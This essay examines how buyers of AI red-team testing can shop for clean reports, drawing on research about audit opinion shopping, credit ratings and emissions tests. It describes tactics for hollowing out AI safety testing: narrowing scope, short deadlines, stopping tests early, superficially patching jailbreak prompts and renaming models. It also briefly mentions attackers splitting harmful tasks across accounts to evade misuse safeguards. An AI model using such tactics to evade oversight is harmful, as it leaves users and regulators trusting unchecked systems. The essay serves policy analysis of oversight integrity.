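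In the red-teaming example, suppose half of buyers run one test and the other half run up to three to get a clean report. Readers know this but cannot tell which buyers are which, so they discount every clean report equally and put the chance of a flaw at 25.6%. That estimate is right on average, but it is too high for buyers who test once (16.7%) and too low for shoppers (32.8%). Flawed systems therefore still get more trust than they should, and buyers who test once get less. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, this leads investors to fund some bad projects they would have refused if they had seen both ratings.

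In the model, the more expensive agency would rather keep its dealings with issuers secret, because issuers will pay more for a rating they can hide. This result gives red-team vendors their own reason not to resist confidentiality terms strongly, even though buyers usually seem to be the ones imposing them.

Some of the bond-market evidence that Sangiorgi and Spatt collect suggests that real readers are more like the rational investors in their model than the investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's. One study of corporate bonds found higher ratings where shopping was more likely, but also found that investors had allowed for this in the price. The evidence on complex mortgage-era products is mixed. Securities with only one rating were the most likely to be downgraded later, which fits shopping, but another study of related products found more defaults among those with more ratings, which does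 not.

A laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, points the other way. Senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Readers of red-team reports get very little such feedback. A customer may rely on a handful of reports a year and never learn whether the systems had serious flaws. So even if readers could see every vendor a buyer had hired, some would probably still not be suspicious enough of a missing report.

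### What readers of red-team reports can see

Most AI red teaming today looks like the secret version of Sangiorgi and Spatt's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes contracts that developers and testers negotiate privately and whose terms outsiders rarely see. Some published accounts do not name the testers. As of January 2026, for example, Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without saying who did them.

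Other companies do name testers, but this is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), let companies answer that they had used outside testers but preferred not to identify them. OpenAI identified some for its o3 model, listing the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and independent labs "such as" METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

That is more disclosure than the form required, but "such as" introduces a list that may be incomplete, and unravelling requires a complete one. If METR's results are missing, a reader who knows the buyer hired METR will wonder why, but that reader has no reason to wonder about a vendor the buyer never named. A buyer can therefore shop by choosing which vendors to name, just as it could by choosing which reports to show. This is why proposals for reform often include a duty to disclose every engagement.

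A buyer may also have an innocent reason to withhold a report. For example, the report may describe a working method for getting dangerous information out of a model, and publishing it would help attackers. Unravelling weakens when readers know that some sellers have good reasons to hold back, because silence is then no longer a clear sign of bad news. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that some secrecy is necessary but argues that it explains only part of what is missing. A buyer can usually reveal that a vendor found something serious without revealing how the attack works.

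Red teaming differs from both models in other ways. When one credit agency gives a high rating and another a low one, either could be wrong, and in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model the two cancel out. But if one vendor finds a reproducible attack that makes a model leak customer records, the model has that flaw even if two other vendors failed to find it. A buyer that then shows only the two clean reports is knowingly hiding a fact rather than just an unfavourable opinion.

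The buyer can also repair the flaw. The calculations so far assume that every vendor tests the same system, but a responsible developer will fix what the first vendor found before hiring the second. If the fix works, the second vendor's clean report is accurate and the developer can fairly rely on it. But a superficial change can look the same from outside. Skreta and Veldkamp note that issuers who receive a bad rating often restructure the asset slightly, so that the old rating no longer applies and nobody has to hear about it. A developer could likewise block the exact prompts in a vendor's report, rename the model version and order a new test, so that the earlier report covers a system that technically no longer exists.

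Shopping among specialist firms is also limited because a full engagement takes time and money, and there are few such firms for frontier models. Automated attack tools are much cheaper to rerun. If their results vary by chance, a buyer can repeat the same scan until it gets a clean result, without hiring a second vendor.

### Narrower tests and shorter ones

A buyer who controls what a vendor examines can get a clean report from a single honest vendor. Suppose flaws are equally likely to be in either half of a system and the contract covers only one half. The vendor finds 80% of the flaws in that half and none in the other, so its overall detection rate drops to 40%. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the system is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. This is higher than the 32.8% chance after shopping among three vendors, even though the buyer has paid for only one.

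If the contract is public, readers can work out that most of the remaining risk, about 31 percentage points, is in the half that nobody tested. The harm comes when the summary they receive omits the exclusion.

The figures are even worse if the buyer already knows where its system is weak. A company whose own engineers have found a problem can leave the affected part of the system out of the contract. The vendor then cannot find the flaw, so every flawed system passes, and a clean report leaves the reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw at 50%, where it started.

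*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that narrow scopes let companies meet their commitments "in form but not in substance". It describes a gap in tests of safeguards against misuse, which usually check whether an attacker can get past the safeguards of a single system. They seldom cover attackers who split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, although researchers have shown that this works and have since found people doing it. A vendor could truthfully report strong resistance to jailbreaks even if this attack still worked. The omission need not be deliberate, since most testers have no access to the company's account-monitoring systems.

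Limiting the testing time has a similar effect. Suppose a vendor needs ten days to reach its 80% detection rate and is equally likely each day to find a flaw it has missed so far. If the buyer allows only three days, the detection rate is 38%, and a clean report leaves a 38% chance of a flaw. Real deadlines are often about that short, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Developers also sometimes update a model mid-test, which can invalidate earlier results and use up part of the time.

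A reader can ask about a short deadline fixed in advance, but it is harder to detect a buyer that watches the work and ends it when the vendor seems close to finding a serious flaw. Testers often have a promising lead before they have an attack that works reliably. If the buyer stops the engagement at that point, the vendor can honestly write that it confirmed no serious flaw, or it may never write a final report. The buyer can then hire another vendor. Lawyers have done something similar in cybersecurity, where one told a security firm to leave a damning assessment as a draft. *Frontier AI Auditing* documents tight deadlines for AI testers but no case of a developer cutting a test short because of what the testers were finding.

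A complete list of vendors would expose a buyer that abandoned one engagement and started another, but not a buyer that kept its only vendor away from the weak part of the system and published everything the vendor wrote. To catch that, readers would also need to know what the buyer asked the vendor to test, how long the vendor had, and whether either changed after the work began.

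## Do companies shop for audit opinions, and does it work?

Financial auditors, like red-team vendors, work for the company they examine, and outsiders rely on their reports. But audit opinions on listed companies are public, and US companies must disclose when they change auditors. Researchers can therefore check whether companies change auditors to get better opinions.

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. A clean opinion carries no warning. The most common bad opinion is a going-concern opinion, which warns of substantial doubt that the company will survive the next year. Bad opinions can push down the share price and make it harder to raise money, so managers have good reason to avoid them.

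In 1988 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defined opinion shopping as the search for an auditor "willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that helps the company meet its reporting objectives, even though the treatment "might frustrate reliable reporting". DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), who quote this definition in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, point out that it covers more than avoiding a bad opinion. A company that expects a clean opinion can still shop for an auditor who will let it report a higher profit. Most research looks only at opinions, which are easier to count.

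*Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988), a law review article, traces concern about opinion shopping to a 1926 speech by a head of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, long before the definition. The article's most blatant example is Broadview Financial Corporation, which the SEC accused in 1985 of overstating its income by about $4 million. Besides its own auditor, Broadview had gone to four of the eight largest accounting firms before it found a firm that would accept its accounting treatment. It corrected its accounts without admitting or denying the accusation.

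Most companies that change auditors do so for ordinary reasons, usually a lower fee. Of those that changed between 1981 and 1984, 19% had recently received a qualified opinion, in which the auditor accepts the accounts with a stated reservation. None gave the opinion as the reason.

Some accountants defended opinion shopping by comparing it to getting a second medical opinion. Rietberg thought the comparison failed because an opinion shopper already knows what answer it wants.

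### Why the first studies found nothing

The early studies compared the last opinion from the old auditor with the first from the new one. Chow and Rice (1982) and Krishnan (1994), among others, found that companies were more likely to change auditors after a bad opinion, but that the new auditor was no more likely to give a clean one. Smith (1986) looked at 139 changes that followed a bad opinion and suspected shopping in only five. Companies seemed either to shop rarely or to shop without success.

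*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) argued that this was the wrong comparison. A manager deciding whether to keep an auditor cares about the opinion that auditor would give this year, and last year's opinion is a poor guide if the company's finances have changed. Nobody can observe what a departed auditor would have written. The best evidence comes from similar companies that kept their auditors, which the early studies had left out.

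### How Lennox's test works

The test has two steps. The first uses companies that changed auditors and companies that did not to estimate how the chance of a bad opinion depends on a company's circumstances. In simplified form,

chance of a bad opinion = Φ(*a* + *b·M* + *c·D* + *d·D·M* + *e·X* + *f·D·X*).

*M* is 1 if last year's opinion was bad and 0 if it was clean. *D* is 1 if the company dismisses its auditor and 0 if it stays. *X* stands for measures such as profit, debt and size, and the other small letters are weights estimated from the data. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the score in brackets into a probability.

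The formula gives two predictions for each company, whatever the company actually did. Setting *D* to 1 gives P1, the chance of a bad opinion if the company switches auditors, and setting *D* to 0 gives P0, the chance if it keeps its current one. The second step tests whether companies are more likely to dismiss their auditors when P0 is higher than P1, after allowing for other things that lead to changes, such as rapid growth.

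A hypothetical furniture maker received a going-concern opinion last year and is still losing money. Its score is 0.25 if it keeps its auditor, so P0 is 60%. In one version of Lennox's later estimates for US companies, switching auditors changes the score of a company that received a bad opinion last year by *c* + *d* = 0.17 − 0.85 = −0.68. Switching would therefore lower the furniture maker's score to −0.43, which makes P1 33%. If the company dismisses its auditor, the dismissal counts as shopping under the test.

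The furniture maker will still get another bad opinion one time in three. In those cases, anyone who compared the two opinions would conclude that the change achieved nothing, although it nearly halved the risk.

A company with a clean opinion last year, by contrast, does better by staying with its auditor. In the same estimates, switching raises its score by 0.17, which would take a 10% chance of a bad opinion to about 13%. If the company stays, the test counts that as shopping too.

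### Britain and the United States

Lennox first applied the test to British companies from 1988 to 1994, and found that they would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to keep their auditors. This result might have been specific to Britain, where companies did not have to notify the stock exchange when they changed auditors. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) therefore repeated the test on US companies from 1996 to 1998, using 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor.

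The gap between P0 and P1 also strongly predicted dismissals in the US. In 142 of the 828 dismissals (17%), switching lowered the company's predicted chance of a bad opinion, by 18 percentage points on average, and Lennox attributes these dismissals to shopping. In the other 686, switching raised the chance by 1.7 points. Across all 828, the average reduction was less than two points, which helps explain why studies that pooled all auditor changes found no benefit.

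The dismissals that Lennox attributes to shopping also came later, on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for other dismissals. A company may wait until it is fairly sure that its auditor will give a bad opinion, may need time to find a more accommodating firm, or may want to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

Lennox also looked at audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit. These committees approved 38% of the shopping dismissals and 65% of the others. A missing approval could mean that the committee took no part in the decision, but Lennox checked records of committee meetings and concluded that committees were objecting. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that had objected. This supports the shopping explanation, because committee members would have known facts about a dismissal that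 the statistical model left out.

### What a predicted opinion can prove

For any one company, either P0 or P1 describes something that never happened. The test can show that dismissals follow the pattern we would expect if managers were avoiding bad opinions, but it can't show why a particular manager dismissed an auditor. Some of the 142 companies may only have wanted a lower fee. Lennox found 163 companies that had stated a reason for the dismissal, most often the fee. It is reassuring that the result held when he dropped them, but most companies gave no reason.

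A more serious problem is that companies that switch auditors may differ from those that stay in ways not recorded in the data. Suppose many struggling companies change auditors just after finding a new investor, and the researcher has no record of the investment. Their new auditors give clean opinions because the companies are now safer. The model would then underestimate P1 for other struggling companies, and new auditors would appear more lenient even if every auditor applied the same standard.

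Even if the new auditor is more lenient, the old one may have been too strict. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes "switching for a different view", where a company honestly thinks its auditor is wrong, from "switching for impaired independence", where it wants an auditor that will give in to pressure. Both lead to more favorable opinions, so Lennox's test cannot tell them apart.

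The companies' later accounts are more informative. Choi and colleagues studied 30,333 annual observations of US companies from 2004 onwards. Companies that seemed to have switched auditors to shop for a better opinion later had to correct their accounts more often than other companies, and their reported profits depended more on discretionary accounting adjustments. They also paid their new auditors more. The corrections are the best evidence that many of the old auditors had been right to object. The fees are weaker evidence, since an honest auditor might also charge more for a risky client.

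### Internal controls and competition between auditors

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave auditors another opinion to publish, on a company's internal controls, which are the procedures meant to keep errors out of the accounts. If there is a reasonable possibility that a significant error would get through, the auditor must report a "material weakness" and give an adverse opinion. A less severe problem is called a "significant deficiency" and doesn't prevent a clean opinion. Deciding between the two takes a lot of judgement, so a client has room to argue, much as an AI developer can argue about the severity of a jailbreak.

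Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied Lennox's test to auditors' opinions on internal controls and found that companies successfully shopped for clean ones. Their main sample covered 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, including 322 auditor dismissals, and every company started with one of the Big Four accounting firms. The evidence was weaker among companies that stayed with the Big Four, which suggests that smaller audit firms were more accommodating.

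They also compared cities using three measures of competition between auditors. By the first, an auditor faces strong competition if its nearest rival has a similar share of local audit fees. The second makes the same comparison within the client's industry, and the third uses the overall concentration of the market. On all three measures, they found evidence of shopping in the more competitive half of markets. In the less competitive half, the main version of the test found none, but an alternative version found some. So shopping was probably concentrated in competitive markets but not confined to them.

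This is some of the most direct evidence on whether competition between examiners lowers their standards. It seems to conflict with Bouvard and Levy's result for sellers limited to one certifier, since a listed company normally has one auditor at a time and competition still seems to have made auditors more lenient. One possible reason is that Bouvard and Levy's result depends on mistakes coming to light quickly, while a weakness in a company's controls can stay hidden for years. But cities with closely matched auditors may also differ from other cities in ways that Newton and colleagues could not measure, so their finding does not prove that competition causes opinion shopping.

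As in Lennox's study, timing mattered. Only 85 of the 322 dismissals came in the second half of the financial year, but the main test detected shopping among these late dismissals in all nine versions of the analysis. It did not detect shopping among the early dismissals in any version. Just over half of the companies that switched late moved to a mid-sized or small auditor, compared with a third of those that switched early.

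Regulators had wondered whether shopping explained the fall in reported material weaknesses, from 629 in the first year after the Act to 141 in 2011. Newton and colleagues think it did not, because shopping was about as strong in 2005–2007 as in 2008–2011.

Ettredge and colleagues (2011) found that companies with adverse opinions on their controls were more likely to dismiss their auditors, but also more likely to choose a better replacement. They concluded that, on average, these companies wanted to improve their reporting or to show that they had improved it.

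Newton and colleagues broadly accept that finding, which is compatible with their own. Of the 322 companies in their sample that changed auditors, 197 moved to another Big Four firm and only 35 went to a small one. The typical company may be trying to repair its reputation while a minority shops for opinions. In Lennox's figures, too, most dismissals brought no predicted benefit.

### Companies close to failure

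The evidence on going-concern opinions since 2002 conflicts. Newton and colleagues found that companies shopped to avoid these opinions before Sarbanes-Oxley, but found no sign of it in 2005–2011. *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, which covers financially distressed US companies from 2004 to 2015, found that companies with a going-concern opinion succeeded in shopping for a clean one. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion*, a 2019 paper by Choi, Chung, Sonu and Zang, found the same.

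Differences in the companies studied probably explain much of the disagreement. The companies in Newton's sample were larger and healthier than average, and fewer than 1% received a going-concern opinion, so there was little shopping to detect. The 2019 paper covered 11,628 company-years from about 3,560 companies, all of which had lost money or had negative operating cash flow. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the results, *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), 57% of the companies shopped. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others.

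The 57% is easy to misread because it includes companies that kept their auditors when staying was the safer choice. Suppose that companies keep or change auditors for reasons unrelated to opinions, that nine in ten keep theirs, and that staying happens to be safer for six in ten. Then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of companies would count as shoppers, even though none of them was shopping. The gap between 16% and 28% also results partly from the researchers' definition of a shopper as a company whose choice lowers its predicted chance of a going-concern opinion.

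The bankruptcies are more persuasive evidence. In the sample, 142 companies later filed for bankruptcy, so auditors would have been justified in warning about them. Of the bankrupt companies that had shopped for opinions, 45% had received clean ones, compared with 19% of those that hadn't shopped.

The shoppers that changed auditors also misstated their accounts more often. Those that stayed were no more likely to correct their accounts later than companies that had not shopped. The researchers suggest that a new auditor gives in more easily because it has not yet recovered the cost of taking on the client. It is also possible that many of the companies that stayed were never shopping. Either way, the harm seems to come from the companies that switched, so the 57% is a poor measure of how common harmful shopping is.

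Shopping fell sharply in 2004–2006, after the US set up a new board to oversee auditors, and then returned to its earlier level.

### Shopping for a higher profit

DeFond and colleagues used accounting estimates to test the SEC's broader definition. For example, if a company decides that a $10 million machine will last ten years instead of five, its yearly charge for wear falls from $2 million to $1 million, and its profit rises by the difference. The new estimate may be honest, and an auditor would find it hard to prove otherwise.

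One study collected 586 changes in accounting estimates from 1,528 US companies that switched auditors between 2004 and 2015, and compared the three years before each switch with the three years after. It focused on changes that raised profit and were made at managers' discretion. The yearly chance of such a change was 2% before the switch and rose by about 2.5 percentage points afterwards.

Other changes of estimate did not become more common after companies switched auditors, as they should have if switching simply coincided with upheaval in the business. The companies that raised their profits in this way after switching were also more likely to restate their earnings downwards later, and tended to have switched late in the year or after a disagreement with the old auditor.

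This design avoids the main weakness of Lennox's test because it uses what companies reported under each auditor instead of predicting what an auditor would have done. It still cannot show whether the new auditors knew what they were allowing. DeFond and colleagues accept that some new auditors may have been fooled, since they knew less about the client than the old auditor did.

Companies may also shop more when investors are optimistic. The American Accounting Association's *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping* summarises a study that found more shopping for internal-control opinions at such times, especially among companies with few institutional shareholders. During these periods, companies were also more likely to switch from a Big Four auditor to a smaller one, and those that shopped were more likely to restate their accounts later.

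### A different partner at the same firm

A company can sometimes get a more lenient auditor without changing firms. The energy company Enron, for example, pressed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, to take Carl Bass off its account after he questioned some of its accounting. This kind of shopping is hard to study where the public doesn't know which partner ran an audit, but in China the partners sign the report.

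In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (2016), Chen, Peng and colleagues applied Lennox's test to 11,919 observations from China between 1998 and 2012. They found that companies improved their opinions by getting the audit firm to replace the partner on their audit. This worked more often for clients that provided more of the audit firm's income, and less often when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. The companies that succeeded also had less reliable earnings.

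Chen and colleagues then compared the partners' records. Where a change of partner had led to a better opinion, the new partner was markedly more inclined to give clean opinions than the old one. This makes it less likely that the companies had simply become healthier.

The result may not apply everywhere. The study focused on China partly because enforcement was weak and auditors there faced little risk of being sued. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) ran the same test on Spanish companies and found successful shopping between audit firms but none between partners of the same firm.

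### When the law decides who stays

Researchers have recently studied what happens when South Korean companies can't freely choose their auditors. From 2000, companies on the country's main stock exchange had to keep an auditor for three years at a time. From 2006 to 2010, listed companies also had to change auditors after two such terms.

*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) applies a variation on Lennox's test to Korean data from 2000 to 2009. It predicts which auditor each company would have chosen if free to choose, then looks at the companies that were legally required to make that same choice. Those required to keep an auditor they would have kept anyway received clean opinions more often and had more irregularities in their accounts. Companies gained nothing from a required change of auditor that they would have made anyway.

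Lee and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the reverse, that compulsory retention reduced opinion shopping in Korea and compulsory rotation increased it. But they compared periods under different rules, whereas the 2025 study compared companies under the same rule. Compulsory retention could reduce total shopping and still protect companies that already had a lenient auditor.

It is debatable whether a company that is obeying the law is shopping. But Korean companies chose their auditors at the start of each three-year term, and those that had benefited from compulsory retention were more likely to keep the same auditor once they were free to leave. Lenders may have become wary of this behaviour. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* cites another 2025 study in which Korean companies suspected of opinion shopping paid more to borrow, especially if they were badly governed.

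## Do testers soften their findings to keep customers?

A company can shop for a favorable audit opinion only if some auditors accept what others refuse. Honest AI testers already differ enough for a buyer to pick the most convenient report. A tester that hopes for repeat business also has a reason to soften its findings.

### Losing a client or losing a reputation

A vendor that finds a serious flaw can report it in full or play it down by grading it as moderate or burying it in a list of minor observations. The vendor may lose the client if it reports the flaw in full, whereas playing it down may damage the vendor's reputation only if the flaw later causes trouble and people connect that trouble with the vendor. A vendor that cared only about money would soften the finding whenever it expected to lose more from an unhappy client than from later exposure.

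Suppose a vendor expects $1 million in profit from future work for a buyer, and reporting a serious flaw raises the chance that the buyer goes elsewhere by 30 percentage points. Reporting it then costs the vendor $300,000 on average. If the vendor softens the finding instead, there is a 10% chance of a public incident. After an incident, there is a 50% chance that outsiders learn who tested the system, which would cost the vendor $4 million in other business. Softening therefore costs 0.1 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $200,000, on average, which is $100,000 less than reporting the flaw. If outsiders always learned who the tester was after an incident, softening would cost $400,000 on average, and the vendor would do better to report the flaw.

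Many testers would report it anyway, out of professional pride or because they care about the harm. But strict vendors can lose clients to lenient ones even if no tester softens a finding. Suppose two vendors have 100 clients each. Every client brings a new system each year, and half of the systems have a serious flaw. As before, the strict vendor finds and reports 80% of flaws and the lenient one 30%. Buyers don't know which vendor is which, but one in five of those who receive a serious finding switches vendors.

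In the first year the strict vendor loses eight clients and gains three. After ten years it has 69 clients and its rival has 131, and the numbers eventually settle at about 55 and 145. The share of flaws the two vendors catch between them falls from 55% to 44%, although neither has changed how it works.

### What strict testers lose

In April 2007 the rating agency Moody's announced tougher standards for commercial mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay investors from a pool of loans on offices, shops and other business property. Moody's wanted a thicker layer of lower-rated bonds to absorb losses before the top-rated ones, and analysts expected this to cut issuers' profits. Managing director Tad Philipp said Moody's used to rate 75% of deals but issuers now left it out of 75%, according to HousingWire's *Moody's Says It's Taking CMBS Hit; Independence has a Price*. Sangiorgi and Spatt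 cite the fall to 25% as a dramatic illustration of how high standards can lose a rating firm business.

The exact figure is uncertain. In the same report Moody's counted eight lost deals out of 12, or two-thirds, and it had an interest in presenting itself as the principled agency. Which deals it lost may be more informative than how many. *Moody's fighting talk on structured CMBS*, a trade-press article, gives a count of seven lost deals out of ten, and Moody's said these had the weakest collateral. If so, the agency lost the deals on which a strict opinion would have been most useful to investors.

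Auditors seem to lose business in the same way, though less of it. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, studied local offices of US audit firms that had given adverse opinions on clients' internal controls. For each additional adverse opinion, an office's client numbers grew 2.2% less over the next year and its fees 6.1% less. These figures exclude clients that left after receiving an adverse opinion, so the loss came from other companies. Clients that left an office with many adverse opinions were also more likely to move to an office with few, and the strict offices ended up with less risky clients. This looks a lot like the example with two vendors, although offices that issue many adverse opinions may also grow more slowly for other reasons.

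An audit firm can also keep the client and replace the person who delivered the bad news. In *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025) followed the partners who lead US audits. Firms were more likely to reassign partners who had issued an adverse opinion on internal controls, and those partners' later clients were less prestigious and paid lower fees.

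*Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners who Give Adverse Internal Control Opinions*, by Ho, summarises the effect sizes from a 2023 draft of the study. The researchers used 8,111 client-years to study changes of partner and 6,514 partner-years to study partners' portfolios, with opinions from 2017 to 2020. Clients whose partner had issued an adverse opinion were about 4.4% more likely to get a new partner within a year, which is a modest difference. The differences in fees were more noticeable. Growth in the partner's average fees was 9% lower, and growth in total fees was 14.7% lower, or about $481,000 on an average portfolio of $3.27 million.

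The published version found that the effects lasted at least three years. They were stronger when the client mattered more to the local office and at firms outside the Big Four. Partners who inherited a client with an adverse opinion and repeated it suffered no penalty. This suggests that firms penalize partners for being the first to issue an adverse opinion, not merely for having a troubled client.

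Bakke and Rowe (2026) worry in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* that partners will learn to avoid adverse opinions that clients deserve. The study measures the penalty for issuing adverse opinions, but not whether partners respond to it. CFO Dive reports that adverse opinions did fall from 16.2% of auditors' reports on internal controls in 2005 to 4.6% in 2020, but some of that fall may reflect better controls.

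### Do testers respond by lowering their standards?

Vehicle emissions tests offer better evidence, because there are millions of them and every station is supposed to apply the same test. The driver wants a pass and suffers very little of the pollution from a faulty car, much like a buyer that would lose more from a finding than from its own share of the harm. The station wants the driver to come back for repairs.

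*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in most versions of the analysis, or roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

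Busy neighbourhoods might simply have better-kept cars, but the researchers controlled for make, model, age, mileage and area, and three further results point to leniency:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby. They had no customers to lose.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's diagnostic computer, which then needs some driving before it can detect the fault again. The rules made this trick easier with cars from before the 2001 model year. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of those older cars by about a quarter of a point, and had almost no effect on newer ones.
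- Competition did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

Each extra rival raised the pass rate at new stations by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 at established ones. A new station has few regular customers and cannot attract more with discounts because prices are fixed. It also has a smaller business to lose if the state catches it cheating.

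The average effect of competition in New York is tiny, but *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) finds a much larger one in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each local market. The paper uses more than 15 million inspections of older cars to measure how existing stations' results changed when a new competitor arrived. The pass rate for the whole inspection, which covers emissions and safety, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so the stations rejected only half as many polluting cars as before.

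The increase began at least two quarters before the competitor opened, when stations already knew it was coming. Barahona and colleagues suggest that stations were building a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution near the affected markets rose by about 20%, so the extra passes probably went to polluting cars.

The effect was largest where a single station had previously faced no competition, and later entrants added little. This could explain the New York result, since most stations there already had competitors. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, where several companies compete, they also found almost no effect, even though other evidence showed that stations there were misreporting.

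Their model of a market with two stations explains why a station's first rival might matter so much. The stations share the same drivers whether both are strict or both are lenient, and leniency puts their licences at risk, so both would be better off strict. But a station that expects the other to be lenient will lose drivers by staying strict. In the model, either both stations report truthfully or both misreport. For AI red teaming, this means that having only a few specialist vendors does little to prevent leniency. Two or three vendors may be enough for buyers to press for softer findings by threatening to switch.

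Credit rating, which takes more expertise, also provides evidence. In December 2010, S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments, without telling investors that its ratings used the new method. SEC enforcement staff alleged that the change produced higher ratings, and that S&P went from rating one commercial-mortgage deal in 2010 to eight by July 2011. The market was also recovering from the financial crisis, so some of that growth might have happened anyway.

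In July 2011, after questions from investors, S&P discovered an inconsistency and withdrew its preliminary ratings of a deal that was about to close. The deal collapsed, and for more than a year nobody hired S&P to rate "fusion" securities, which combine large and small commercial mortgages. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) examines what S&P did to get back into this market. It compares S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same securities. After the lockout, but not before it, S&P's ratings were on average 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher, equivalent to rating one to three securities in ten a notch too generously.

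The gap was wider for large deals and for issuers that brought a lot of business. It didn't appear in other kinds of commercial-mortgage security, where S&P had not lost market share. Selection could still explain part of the gap, because issuers hear an agency's preliminary view before they choose, and may have hired S&P only for deals it viewed favorably. But in cases that S&P settled, the SEC (2015) also accused it of loosening its criteria to obtain business and then obscuring the changes from investors.

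### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. Its owner, the mining company Vale, had to regularly declare to the mining regulator whether the dam was stable, and an outside auditor also had to sign these declarations.

CGU's *Relatório Final* gives the most detailed official account of the auditor's role. It is the report of an administrative case that Brazil's Comptroller General brought against the German certification group TÜV SÜD. Vale had replaced another engineering firm, Tractebel, with TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary for the June 2018 stability declaration. According to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato, police and prosecutors found that Vale had dropped an auditor for refusing to certify the dam. The outlet dates the dismissal to September 2018. In June and September, TÜV SÜD signed declarations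 that the dam was stable.

The dispute is largely about the dam's factor of safety, a measure of stability that compares the forces holding the dam together with those pushing it towards failure. A dam with a factor above 1 should hold. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for the case in which water cannot drain from the waste quickly enough when the load changes. The minimum under regulations and good practice is between 1.1 and 1.6, depending on the circumstances, and Vale's own target was 1.3.

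The CGU committee concluded that TÜV SÜD knew the declarations should have been negative. Its evidence included the replacement of Tractebel, staff messages, and Vale's choice of TÜV SÜD over another consultancy for further work on the dam. It did not decide whether the declarations contributed to the collapse.

TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary denied wrongdoing. It argued that no rule required a factor of 1.3, that companies often change auditors, and that separate departments handled its auditing and consulting. It also said it had recommended 17 safety measures, which Vale failed to carry out. Its best argument is that its figure was lower than those of earlier auditors, while Tractebel had copied old results. A firm that wanted only to please Vale could have copied them too. But TÜV SÜD then ignored its own calculation when it signed a declaration, so the calculation did not help the people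 living below the dam. CGU restated its finding of liability in *Nota Técnica 2449/2024* (2024), after TÜV SÜD asked it to reconsider.

Vale may also have misled its auditors. In a complaint excerpted in NYU Law's record of the case, the SEC (2022) accused the company of deceiving investors. It alleged that Vale had knowingly used unreliable laboratory data, concealed important information from auditors, and manipulated safety audits since 2016. The case ended in March 2023 with Vale paying $55.9 million.

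Red-team vendors face a similar choice when they have found a problem and must decide how to grade it. There is no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so a vendor has even more room than a dam engineer to judge a worrying result good enough.

### When does a missed flaw hurt the tester?

The usual reply is that testers depend on their reputations. Baghai and Becker call reputation the standard explanation of why credit ratings stayed useful for so long even though issuers paid for them. An agency caught giving inaccurate ratings would lose future business, so it had a reason to get them right.

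There is good evidence that auditors lose business when their failures become public. When a company has to correct its published accounts, everyone can see that the audit missed something and which firm signed it. Studies reviewed by Cowle and Rowe found that companies are more likely to dismiss their auditor after such a correction, and that the local audit office loses market share. Audit firms also act on their own. *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, by Aobdia and Petacchi, studies a period when the public did not know which partner had led an audit. Corrections still led to changes of partner, even at the partner's other clients, and the paper examines firms' internal quality controls as the likely reason.

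But Cowle and Rowe point out that this evidence is ambiguous. A correction embarrasses both the client and the auditor, so clients may be avoiding auditors who do poor work or auditors associated with embarrassment. An adverse opinion on internal controls helps separate these explanations because it makes only the client look bad and suggests that the auditor worked carefully. Offices that issued such opinions grew more slowly, which fits the second explanation. A tester that readers trust can therefore still have a bad reputation with the buyers who pay it.

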